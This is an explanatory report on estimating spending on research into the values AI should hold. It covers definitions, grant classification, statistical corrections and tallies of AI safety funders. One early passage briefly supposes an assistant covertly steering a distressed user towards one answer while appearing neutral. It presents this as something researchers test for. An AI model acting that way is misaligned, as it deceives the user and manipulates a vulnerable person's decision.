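# How much is spent on research into the values AI should hold

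## What the question asks and why there is no official figure

Research into the values AI should hold covers which values, goals or norms AI systems should follow, and who should decide them and how. Philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and staff at AI companies all do this work. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the assistants Claude and ChatGPT, each publish a long document on how their models should behave. Values research includes writing such a document and asking a few thousand members of the public what should be in it.

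Companies, foundations and governments pay for research into the values AI should hold, but nobody knows with any precision how much they spend, because no statistical office counts it. Any total has to come from records made for other purposes, and it depends heavily on what one includes.

### One request and three kinds of work

Suppose a woman's father has dementia. He once made her promise never to put him in a care home, but his doctor now thinks he is unsafe living with her. She asks an AI assistant whether she may break the promise.

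Someone has to decide what a good reply would be. The assistant could give a verdict, set out the considerations and let her decide, or treat the promise as settling the matter. Decent people disagree about the promise and about how far a machine should press a view on someone in distress. Großmann (2026) makes the general point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even a single decision may have no agreed right outcome. Values research includes working out what the assistant should do here and who gets to decide.

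Now suppose the company has decided that the assistant should lay out the considerations, give an opinion only if she asks for one, and invent nothing about the law. Getting a model to do that every time, however she phrases the request and however hard she pushes, is technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend and avoid harm, whatever the intended values are. Researchers train the model, try to trick it, and look for signs that it steers her towards one answer while appearing neutral, and they can do most of this without an opinion on promises.

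The assistant may also not be capable enough. It may know little about dementia, or fail to follow a forty-page medical file. Money spent on making AI systems able to do more, including on computing power, is capabilities spending.

Philosophers make much the same distinctions. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in using "ethical alignment" for choosing the right goals and "technical alignment" for building a system that robustly pursues the goals its designers intend. Capability is separate from both. For example, a program that loses a video game may be pursuing some other goal, or it may be trying to win and playing badly.

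In the laboratory, work on values is hard to separate from technical work. A standard way to shape an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the assistant trains to score well with the second model. Ranking the possible replies to the daughter is a value judgement, but the rankings are used in technical work. Dung points out that the finished model often does better on tests of ability too. In a well-known 2022 experiment, the researchers deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and let the paid raters judge. A bookkeeper would classify that project as engineering, even though the raters' job was to decide what a good answer is.

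### From one assistant to a whole society

Even if the daughter gets exactly the reply the company intended, the overall result may not be good for families or for people who never use the app. Millions of other people also write in about their troubles, and the company may earn more the longer they keep talking. Societal alignment research addresses this problem by studying how AI systems, and the institutions around them, can serve a whole society and not only the user or the developer.

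*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of social media feeds that companies tune to keep people scrolling. The feed does what its operator wants, but a user's wish for connection turns into an engagement measure, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue, which no longer reflects that wish. The paper proposes aligning institutions at the same time as AI systems. Großmann reaches a similar position by a different argument, that well-aligned systems can still produce a harmful whole through competition and feedback between them.

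A project on how citizens should decide what AI may do plainly belongs in a count of spending on AI values. A project on whether trading programs destabilise markets is a much weaker candidate, but the field's vocabulary gives little help in telling the two apart. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence little by little as AI spreads, calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in systems that mix people and machines. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) uses "societal AI alignment" for something closer to sociology, the study of the decisions inside organisations that form a model's values. Edelman and colleagues warn that "sociotechnical alignment", the usual name for the wider field, risks becoming an umbrella term. Because each broader reading of the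 label adds more grants to the total, this report uses three nested definitions, a narrow, a middle and a broad one.

### Who pays, and what records they leave

Companies record what they spend on salaries and computing in their accounts. Anthropic's accounts were private until 26 October 2026, the date on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) treats it as the first real look at the company's finances. Such accounts usually sort costs by broad function, such as research, sales and administration, so the pay of a philosopher who drafts principles for a model and that of an engineer who makes its training faster both count as research and development.

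Foundations publish grant lists, which typically give the recipient, the amount, the date and a sentence or two on the purpose. These lists are the most direct evidence of spending on values research, because the funder sometimes states that a grant was for that research. A grant for the general support of a university centre is much harder to classify.

Governments keep databases of research awards, with an abstract for each project. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, used 13 such sources in *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*. They included the databases of the US National Science Foundation, Britain's research councils and the European Commission. The OECD counted a project as AI-related if its abstract contained one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such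 as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it. It would work badly for values research, because the obvious search terms, "value", "norm" and "alignment", all have other ordinary meanings in computer science.

### Why official statistics have no line for it

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) and the Census Bureau jointly sponsor a large, mandatory survey of business research in the United States. NCSES asks companies to divide their spending by type of work (basic research, applied research, development), type of cost and technology. Artificial intelligence is one of the technologies, but the published table does not separate out spending on safety or values. For 2022, NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* reports $37 billion for AI across about 3,960 companies, with a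 note that more than half of the estimate comes from filling in and reweighting for missing answers. Approved researchers can study the confidential individual returns in secure data centres, but that would not help here because NCSES never asked companies how much of their AI spending went to safety or values.

Federal agencies report their computing research through a coordinating programme called NITRD. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) divides the funding into twelve areas, one of which is AI. The description of the AI area mentions research that "ensures protection of free speech and American values", in the same sentence as worker empowerment and the reduction of AI risks. The budget tables break down funding by agency and area, so the amount for that research is unknown.

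International bodies have struggled to measure spending even on AI as a whole. According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, published figures mix actual expenditure with soft commitments, budget allocations and political plans that run over several years. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission released a framework for estimating the spending indirectly. It multiplies an existing total, such as a country's research spending, by the share that appears to be AI, judged by patents and publications. If AI made up 5 per cent of both patents and publications, about 5 per cent of research spending would count as AI spending. Patents are no use for estimating spending on values research, because hardly anyone patents its results, but shares of publications might still give a rough guide.

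### Money promised, held and passed on

Even where a record names a sum, that sum may not be what anybody spent in a year.

A commitment is money promised, often over several years, while a disbursement is money paid out in a given year. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded a round of AI safety grants. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early tally, tried to count money in the year the work was done, so it assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the remaining 32 per cent later. On that schedule, a $10 million award made in 2015 counts as no spending that year and $3.7 million in 2016. Counting the whole award in 2015 would show spending rising that year, before the work had started, and falling in 2016, when it began.

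Public budgets add another complication because they can include money that the government has requested but the legislature has not yet granted. NITRD's May 2026 report gives actual figures for the 2024 fiscal year, estimates for 2025 and only requests for 2026, so the newest figures are the least certain.

Readers can just as easily confuse a stock (what somebody holds at one moment) with a flow (what goes out over a period). Suppose a foundation with $1 billion in assets pays out 5 per cent a year and gives a tenth of its grants to values research. It spends $5 million a year on that research, a two-hundredth of the $1 billion likely to appear in a headline. The same gap exists on a larger scale at companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had committed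 itself to roughly $800 billion of computing. None of these figures is a year's spending. Cash on hand can stay level even while a company spends enormous sums, because customers' payments replace what goes out. Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Regranting, in which one funder passes on money it received from another, creates a different error, double counting. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a smaller fund, which keeps $1 million for running costs and awards $9 million to researchers. If both publish their grants, adding the two lists gives $19 million, although the foundation gave only $10 million and only $9 million reached researchers. Real chains can be longer. Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy both gave the Future of Life Institute money that it passed on to a strategy research centre connected with Oxford's Future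 of Humanity Institute. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counts this money once, at the Oxford end, and notes that it may have missed other cases.

These mistakes do not cancel out, because double counting and misreading stocks always raise a total, while booking commitments mostly shifts money into the wrong year.

### What people want the figure for

A spending figure would help donors judge whether a field is neglected. Someone deciding where to give a million dollars would want to know whether the field already has a hundred million or almost nothing. Claims that work on values and society is neglected are common. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for instance, argues that there is no compelling positive vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. A spending figure would help quantify such claims, but a low figure would not prove them,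 because conceptual work costs little. A philosopher needs only a salary and a library, while a technical safety team may need a great many chips. Spending also depends on how much researchers are paid. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that a researcher who leaves a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI costs about ten times as much, without necessarily having ten times the effect.

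Funders also need the number to set budgets. The OECD presents its measurements as a baseline for asking whether governments invest enough in AI, and in the right areas. The 2017 tally served a similar purpose on a small scale. In it, funding for non-technical work had grown more slowly than the AI safety field as a whole, and the results suggested where gaps might open.

Spending figures also help outsiders check public statements. US strategy documents had increasingly emphasised "trustworthy AI", but the National Science Foundation offered no overview of its spending on it. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, analysts drew 100 grants at random for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022 and sorted them by hand. About 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money went to trustworthy AI, with no upward trend. The analysts admit that the sorting involved a good deal of personal judgement,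 but they would probably have noticed a large shift in priorities. Outsiders could check companies in the same way. Anthropic's filing gives its public purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and an outsider might fairly ask how much it spends on working out what that benefit is.

Published tallies do not give this figure, since most of them measure "AI safety" or "trustworthy AI". The Federation of American Scientists divided trustworthy AI into interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy, and had no category for values. Fairness comes closest, but its sample project is about training racial or gender biases out of a model. That is engineering once somebody has decided which associations count as biases, and the decision is seldom trivial. Großmann cites a method that removes the link between "receptionist" and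 "female" from a language system but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". The 2017 safety tally covers organisations that work explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence and leaves out policy work on nearer problems. A study of whose moral views a chatbot should follow could be counted in both tallies or in neither. Estimating spending on values research therefore means going through individual grants, teams and papers and deciding how much of each counts.

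## Rules for deciding which spending counts

Anyone going through grants one at a time has to settle beforehand what belongs in each of the three nested counts.

The narrow count covers work on which values AI systems should hold and who should decide them. In the case of the woman who promised never to put her father in a care home, it includes a philosopher's work on whether the assistant should give a view on the promise, and a lawyer's work on whether the company, a regulator or the user should make that choice.

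The middle count adds the methods that such decisions rely on: finding out what people think the assistant should tell the daughter (eliciting values), turning a few thousand conflicting answers into one policy (combining them), and testing which values the finished model shows (measuring them). It also adds cooperation between AI systems, such as how the daughter's assistant should bargain with a care home's booking agent when each acts for a different party. The last addition is the moral status of AI, meaning whether an AI system could have interests that matter for their own sake. Moral status is not in the narrow count because a finding that a model can suffer would not tell anyone how the model should answer the daughter, though one could argue for including it there, since a being with interests might deserve a say.

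The broad count also includes research on fairness, effects on work, governance (the laws, standards and institutions that control AI) and other topics in AI and society. It covers most societal alignment research, along with some projects that have little to do with values. For example, a study of whether trading programs destabilise markets falls only in the broad count.

Each count contains the one before it, so adding the three totals would count work in the narrowest count three times. All three exclude capabilities spending and technical safety research, which takes the makers' intentions as given.

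### Six cases

A model's constitution is a document, like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, that describes how the model should behave. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, argue about it and make recommendations.

| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a model's constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes | The drafters choose the values |
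| Training a model to follow instructions | No | No | No | The aim is a model that does as its user asks |
| A citizens' assembly on chatbot behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | The assembly is a way of deciding whose view prevails |
| Fairness in hiring software | No | No | Yes | The project usually takes a standard of fairness as given |
| A labour-market study | No | No | Yes | It measures what AI does to jobs |
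| AI welfare research | No | Yes | Yes | It concerns the moral status of AI |

Instruction training is the hardest of these to classify. It relies on the value judgements of paid raters, but its goal is a model that does what it is told, so the narrow count excludes it. The narrow count would include a study of whose rankings a company ought to use, even if the same engineers ran it on the same data.

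The other cases can move between counts in the same way. If researchers compare different formats for citizens' assemblies, or write software for running them, they are working on methods, so the money belongs in the middle count. If a hiring project asks which idea of fairness the software should follow, and whether applicants get a say in it, the project moves from the broad count to the narrow one. The right count therefore depends on the question the money is meant to answer, not on the topic. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, considered a hypothetical study of what makes a résumé-ranking program give a résumé a high score, and classified it as interpretability, the effort to explain how models reach their outputs.

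### Splitting a grant among its aims

Many grants pay for several things. The primary-purpose rule assigns the whole of a grant to its main aim, while fractional attribution splits it among all of them. With fractional attribution, the spending in a given year is:

annual spending = sum of (amount × fraction on values ÷ years)

The total covers every grant active in that year. For example, a foundation might give a university team $900,000 over three years. The team would spend 35 per cent on citizens' panels about what a chatbot should tell people facing hard family decisions, 25 per cent on software for combining the panels' answers, and 40 per cent on training a model to act on the result.

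The narrow count includes only the panels, so the grant contributes $900,000 × 0.35 ÷ 3, or $105,000 a year. The middle count also includes the software, which raises the fraction to 0.60 and the contribution to $180,000 a year. The grant contributes the same amount to the broad count, because the project has no wider societal part.

Dividing by the number of years assumes that the team spends at a steady rate. If the grant starts on 1 July, the first calendar year should get six of the thirty-six months of funding, which is $52,500 for the narrow count. A tally could also assign different shares to different years, as the 2017 tally of AI safety funding did, but that requires knowing something about how the grantees spend.

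Under the primary-purpose rule, the amount counted for the same grant depends on how finely the sorter divides its aims. If the three aims are listed separately, training is the largest at 40 per cent, so the whole grant is excluded from every count. But a sorter who combines the panels and the software as "values work" gets 60 per cent for that aim, and puts the full $300,000 a year in the middle count. The team actually spends $180,000 a year on such work.

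The primary-purpose rule omits values work done inside engineering projects and counts engineering done inside values projects. Over many grants, some of these errors cancel, but the two kinds may not be the same size. For example, a hundred engineering grants of $1 million a year, each with 5 per cent for values work, include $5 million a year of values work that the rule leaves out.

Fractional attribution would count that $5 million if the sorter knew the fractions, but people outside a project usually don't. A grant abstract may list three aims without showing how the budget is divided among them, and a sorter who guesses 10 per cent when the true share is 5 doubles the estimate. Such errors matter most for joint costs inside companies, which are so large that one percentage point may exceed the total of a foundation's grants.

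Fractional attribution is the better rule where a budget or staffing plan shows how the money was split. Where there is only a title and a short abstract, the primary-purpose rule is better, because a reader can at least judge a project's main aim. It also helps to know how much money lies near the boundary. The Federation of American Scientists' figure of 10 to 15 per cent for trustworthy AI counted projects by primary aim, and it rose to about 18 per cent when the analysts included projects with only a partial focus on it. The higher figure is an upper limit rather than a fractional attribution, because it counts the whole of every partly relevant grant.

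### How official statistics sort research

Government statisticians have faced the same problem for decades. They usually follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for measuring research and development (R&D). To apply it, they decide first whether an activity is research, and then what the research is for.

The OECD chapter *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015) gives five tests for whether work counts as research. The work must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that others could use or reproduce.

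These tests give odd results for several of the six cases. A standard citizens' assembly would probably fail, because the OECD excludes routine projects that apply established social science methods to a particular problem. It might pass if it used original techniques for questioning the participants. For philosophy, the OECD suggests judging by the institution where the work is done, which could exclude work outside recognised research bodies. A philosopher who writes at a university about what a chatbot should tell the daughter is therefore doing research, but may not be when drafting a constitution at an AI company.

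Instruction training may or may not count as R&D. Software development counts only if finishing it depends on a scientific or technological advance, so a new training method would qualify, but customising a product by known methods generally would not. Statisticians find this rule hard to apply, and after widespread requests the OECD drafted extra guidance, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025). The five tests are too strict for a count of values spending, because a company that pays for a conventional citizens' assembly has spent money on deciding what values its model should have, even if nobody learned a new research method.

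Another chapter, the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), recommends a version of the primary-purpose rule. Its example is a defence ministry that pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military posts. The research is about energy, but statisticians should classify it as defence because that is why the government funds it. The OECD prefers this approach partly because researchers often can't report the government's motives, while the budget shows them.

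The manual lists fourteen such purposes, and neither AI nor values is among them. The nearest is "political and social systems, structures and processes", which covers social change, discrimination and the social side of work. It would include the labour-market study and perhaps a government-funded assembly. A philosopher's research paid for from a university's general funding goes under "general advancement of knowledge". The manual also lists research fields, placing computer science among the natural sciences, and ethics with philosophy and religion among the humanities. That list has no heading for work that combines computer science and ethics.

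The OECD lets countries record secondary purposes, but these come from the same recommended list of fourteen, so they would still not show spending on AI values. A government could add its own label to its internal records, but the budget figures would still cover only government money. Data on work by companies and foundations would have to come from other sources. The OECD also counts a multi-year project in the year or years in which the government budgets for it, even if the work comes later.

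Official statisticians count a fraction of an institution's budget as research when the institution also does other work. The OECD advises them to estimate that fraction and publish it. The OECD and European Commission's framework for AI spending, set out in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, uses fractions for teaching as well as research. According to the OECD's summary, if a tenth of a country's university programmes are about AI, a tenth of its university teachers' pay counts as AI investment.

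The fraction of funding that counts can also differ between the funder's books and the recipient's. In another of the manual's examples, a government gives a university 100 units of money and allocates 30 by research criteria, but the university can spend 40 on research one year and 20 the next. Similarly, a foundation that describes a grant as "half for ethics" has stated an intention and may never learn how the money was spent.

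### Why rare categories are easy to overcount

A large award database has too many abstracts for anyone to read them all, so analysts often use a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. It may be a list of search words or a language model. Two measures of its accuracy are sensitivity, the share of values grants that it flags, and specificity, the share of all other grants that it does not flag.

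A classifier that seems accurate can still greatly overstate the size of a small field. If 200 of the 10,000 grants in a database (2 per cent) are on values, a classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity will find 180 of them. If it also has 95 per cent specificity, it will wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 9,800, which is 490 grants. It will then have flagged 670 grants, of which only 180, about 27 per cent, are on values. An analyst who reported that 6.7 per cent of the grants were on values would overstate the field more than threefold.

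The problem arises because there are 49 other grants for every values grant, so a small error rate among the others produces more false flags than there are values grants. If half the grants were on values, the same classifier would flag 47.5 per cent of the database, and about 95 per cent of its flags would be right.

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, used keywords to find US federal grant notices about AI, a much easier subject to search for than the values AI should hold. They searched 40,514 notices inviting grant applications for terms such as "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", and got 633 matches. They read these by hand and removed the irrelevant ones, such as notices that mentioned AI only in a boilerplate appendix, which left 407. The 226 they removed were less than 1 per cent of the notices searched but over a third of the matches. A search for "values"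 or "alignment" would almost certainly do worse.

There is a standard correction, which epidemiologists use when a medical test makes mistakes. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. The flagged share is made up of true cases that the test catches and other cases that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

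Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives the original 2 per cent. The formula doesn't work if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. Such a classifier flags values grants and other grants at the same rate, so its flags can't help distinguish them.

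When a category is rare, the corrected share depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If 6.7 per cent is flagged, the corrected share is 3.1 per cent at a specificity of 96 per cent, 0.8 per cent at 94 per cent, and below zero at 93 per cent. The analyst can at least tell from a negative share that an input is wrong or that chance has distorted a small sample, but a share of 3.1 per cent looks plausible even if the assumed specificity is too high.

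Estimating specificity requires sorting a large sample of grants by hand and comparing the results with the classifier's. If the sample contains 200 grants that are not on values, uncertainty about specificity alone gives the estimate of 2 per cent a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.8 percentage points. With 2,000 such grants, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

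Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same weakness. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of the 225 who took a rapid HIV test were positive, or 5.3 per cent. After correction, the estimate was 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the test's specificity from only 32 people without the virus. The correction removed a likely bias but left the estimate too uncertain to be of much use.

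The formula corrects only the number of grants, so if the classifier tends to flag large computing grants by mistake, the dollar total will still be too high. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula separately to groups with different error rates. An analyst could do the same for small and large grants if each group had enough hand-sorted examples.

For a small field, it is often better to read everything the classifier flags, as Bateyko and Levy did. In the example, one person could read the 670 flagged abstracts in a week or two and remove the 490 false matches. The total would still omit the 20 values grants that the classifier missed. They are scattered among the 9,330 unflagged grants, so a random check of 500 would find only about one. A hand-checked total is therefore likely to be somewhat low, but that error is much smaller than a threefold overestimate.

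### Whether human sorters agree

All of this assumes the hand-sorted answer is correct, but people sorting grants disagree too. The usual check is to have two raters independently sort the same grants under the same written rules, then compare their answers.

The raw rate of agreement between raters is misleading when the category is rare. Suppose two raters each read the abstracts of 1,000 grants and pick out 20 as values research, but only 10 grants appear on both lists. They agree about those 10 and the 970 that neither picked, which is 98 per cent of the total. If each had chosen 20 grants at random, they would still have agreed on about 96 per cent, because both reject nearly every grant.

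Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa equals 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Here it is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. This describes two raters who share only half their picks better than the raw agreement of 0.98 does.

A low kappa often means that the rules are vague. The raters can discuss the grants they disagreed on, rewrite the rules and try again on a fresh batch, since agreement on grants they have already discussed is weak evidence that the new rules are clear. Narrower questions tend to help. Raters may be able to answer "Does this project study who should decide how a model behaves?" from the abstract, whereas "Is this about values?" leaves each of them to define "values". Analysts at the Federation of American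 Scientists split trustworthy AI into specific research areas partly in the hope of better agreement.

High agreement does not show that the raters are right, because both may be following the same bad rule, such as one that puts every fairness project in the narrow count. Another option is to ask the researchers themselves. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained a classifier on researchers' own judgements of how their work served the United Nations' development goals. Researchers know their projects far better than someone reading an abstract does, but they have a motive to claim relevance to whatever funders currently favour.

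Raters who disagree about individual grants can still arrive at the same total. If every grant in the example were worth $300,000, each rater would report $6 million of values research, even though half the grants on each list were missing from the other. Publishing the sorted list with the total lets other people see which grants are in dispute and how much money they account for.

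## Lists of grants by AI safety funders

The closest thing to a list of grants for research into the values AI should hold is a handful of tallies of AI safety funding, which people in that field have compiled since about 2017. The annual totals rise from about $9 million to more than $500 million, partly because the compilers counted different things.

### The early counts

The blog post *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI* estimated in early 2017 that the world spent about $9 million a year on alignment research for human-level AI. About $5 million went to 24 technical research projects, which had a median annual budget of $100,000. The other $4 million went to 20 projects in related efforts, such as recruitment and qualitative studies, which had a median budget of $57,000.

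The post's data come from Sebastian Farquhar, who compiled *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. His totals are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. A figure of $9 million fits that series, but this doesn't confirm the figure because both counts use the same database. According to the post, the database's definition of alignment research is also much broader than the one its writer would have used.

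Farquhar counted organisations' budgets and the time of safety researchers at companies. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he used its mix of projects to estimate the fraction that counted. His total includes everything the community then thought of as its own work, and one group that taught rationality may have accounted for more than a tenth of it. He lists ethics research only as one of several activities that had recently begun.

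### The 2024 table

A later overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024. Its compiler added up the AI safety grants in the main funders' databases and included rough figures for programmes without a database. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $63.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives, contributed $13.2 million. The US National Science Foundation and a one-off OpenAI grant programme contributed about $10 million each. The rest came from the Future of Life Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and several smaller sources. The compiler estimated the cost of companies' own safety teams separately.

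The overview covers research on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks. It explicitly excludes effects on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. That leaves out much of the research in the broad count and possibly some in the narrow one, since someone sorting studies could easily class one on whose values a chatbot should follow as ethics.

The table probably also counts a little money twice. The National Science Foundation's $10 million was half of a two-year, $20 million programme, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

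Forecasts for the same year were much less accurate. A reader of an earlier version of the overview had projected $189 million for 2024, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, but the updated overview estimated that the institute gave about $5 million.

### The 2026 bulletin

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most recent tally. Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public, and it updates the bulletin regularly for people who are looking for grants. Many of the figures are best guesses. The edition of 1 November 2026 gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

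| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
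| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other large donors on which grants to make. Macroscopic, formerly called Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss non-profit.

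The 2026 column contains targets and guesses of very uneven quality. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an earlier edition posted on the forum LessWrong, described Longview's giving as having already tripled and projected $350 million for the year. That projection came from doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The two figures differ by $150 million, which is more than the total of the 2024 table.

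The bulletin lists $40 million in 2026 for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. That figure is based on private communications. Manifund's grant database lists $25 million for the same fund and year.

### Why the total jumped

On the face of it, AI safety funding rose fivefold in a single year, from $111 million in 2024 to $566 million in 2025. Setting the two tables against the funders' own figures accounts for the difference of $455 million as follows:

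| Reason | Change, in $ million |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving gave more, by its own figures | +183 |
| The 2024 table counted less of Coefficient's giving than Coefficient does | +104 |
| The 2025 table counts more of it than Coefficient does | +58 |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row changed scope | +22 |
| Changes at Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund | +2 |
| Four funders appear only in the 2025 table | +115 |
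| Several funders appear only in the 2024 table | −29 |

The first row comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who enter the field). By that measure, Coefficient's giving doubled. Comparing the two tables would suggest more than sixfold growth, because the 2024 overview includes only $63.6 million, while Manifund added together two of Coefficient's funds, one of which ($85 million) covers global catastrophic risks more widely.

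The figures in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's row nearly triple, although its giving fell. The 2024 figure of $13.2 million covers only the AI grants among $19.86 million of recommendations. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists additional rounds that year, including one for safeguards built into computer chips. Manifund reports the fund's own annual totals as $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025.

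Longview is the largest funder that appears only in the 2025 table. It directed $60 million that year, more than double its 2024 total, so the 2024 table omits less than $30 million from Longview. Macroscopic also existed in 2024 but is not in that year's table. The 2025 table, in turn, leaves out the Future of Life Institute, though the bulletin notes eight grants from the institute that year worth $7.08 million.

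A fairer comparison uses only funders with a usable figure for both years. If Longview's 2024 figure was $30 million, then Coefficient, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund together gave about $246 million in 2024 and $453 million in 2025. Their total grew by about 85 per cent, which is fast but much less than a fivefold increase.

The expected rise to $1.85 billion in 2026 also includes both increased giving and newly counted funders. Funders with no giving or no figure for 2025 account for $416 million of the rise. Some of them were already active. Astralis, for example, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, gave over $30 million in its first 18 months. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s compiler remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders had all been in the field for a long time. For example, Tallinn's share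 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round is $34.1 million, about what he gave in 2025. Nearly all of the fund's increase comes from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder with $29 million and was already paying for most of Coefficient's grants.

### Commitments, private grants and repeats

Much of the money that funders commit in 2026 will pay for work in later years. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Those two grants total about $138 million in commitments, but only about $58 million a year in spending if the recipients spend at a steady rate.

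As recently as March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

Coefficient's public grants database is also incomplete. It lists 189 grants in 2025 for its main AI fund, but according to the chief executive's letter, the technical safety team alone made more than 200, worth $157 million. The gap is wider for 2026. By the autumn, the database showed only about $287 million from the two funds in the bulletin's count. Manifund names three large grants that the database omits: the Redwood grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

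Longview discloses even less. It sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its public funds.

Double counting between rows matters much less. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot began making grants at scale in 2026, so the same money can appear under Coefficient in one year and BlueDot in the next. The Long-Term Future Fund is spending about $2.8 million of its remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which has its own row, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund. Even if Coefficient funded all of BlueDot's grants, the double counting would come to about $17 million in 2026, under 1 per cent of the total.

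Adding lists kept by recipients to these is more likely to count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research group, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's supporters, so adding the $30 million to the funders' totals would double-count much of it.

### Sorting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants

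The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the best place to look for values research because it names nearly every recipient and amount. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommendations. About $9.7 million of that is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

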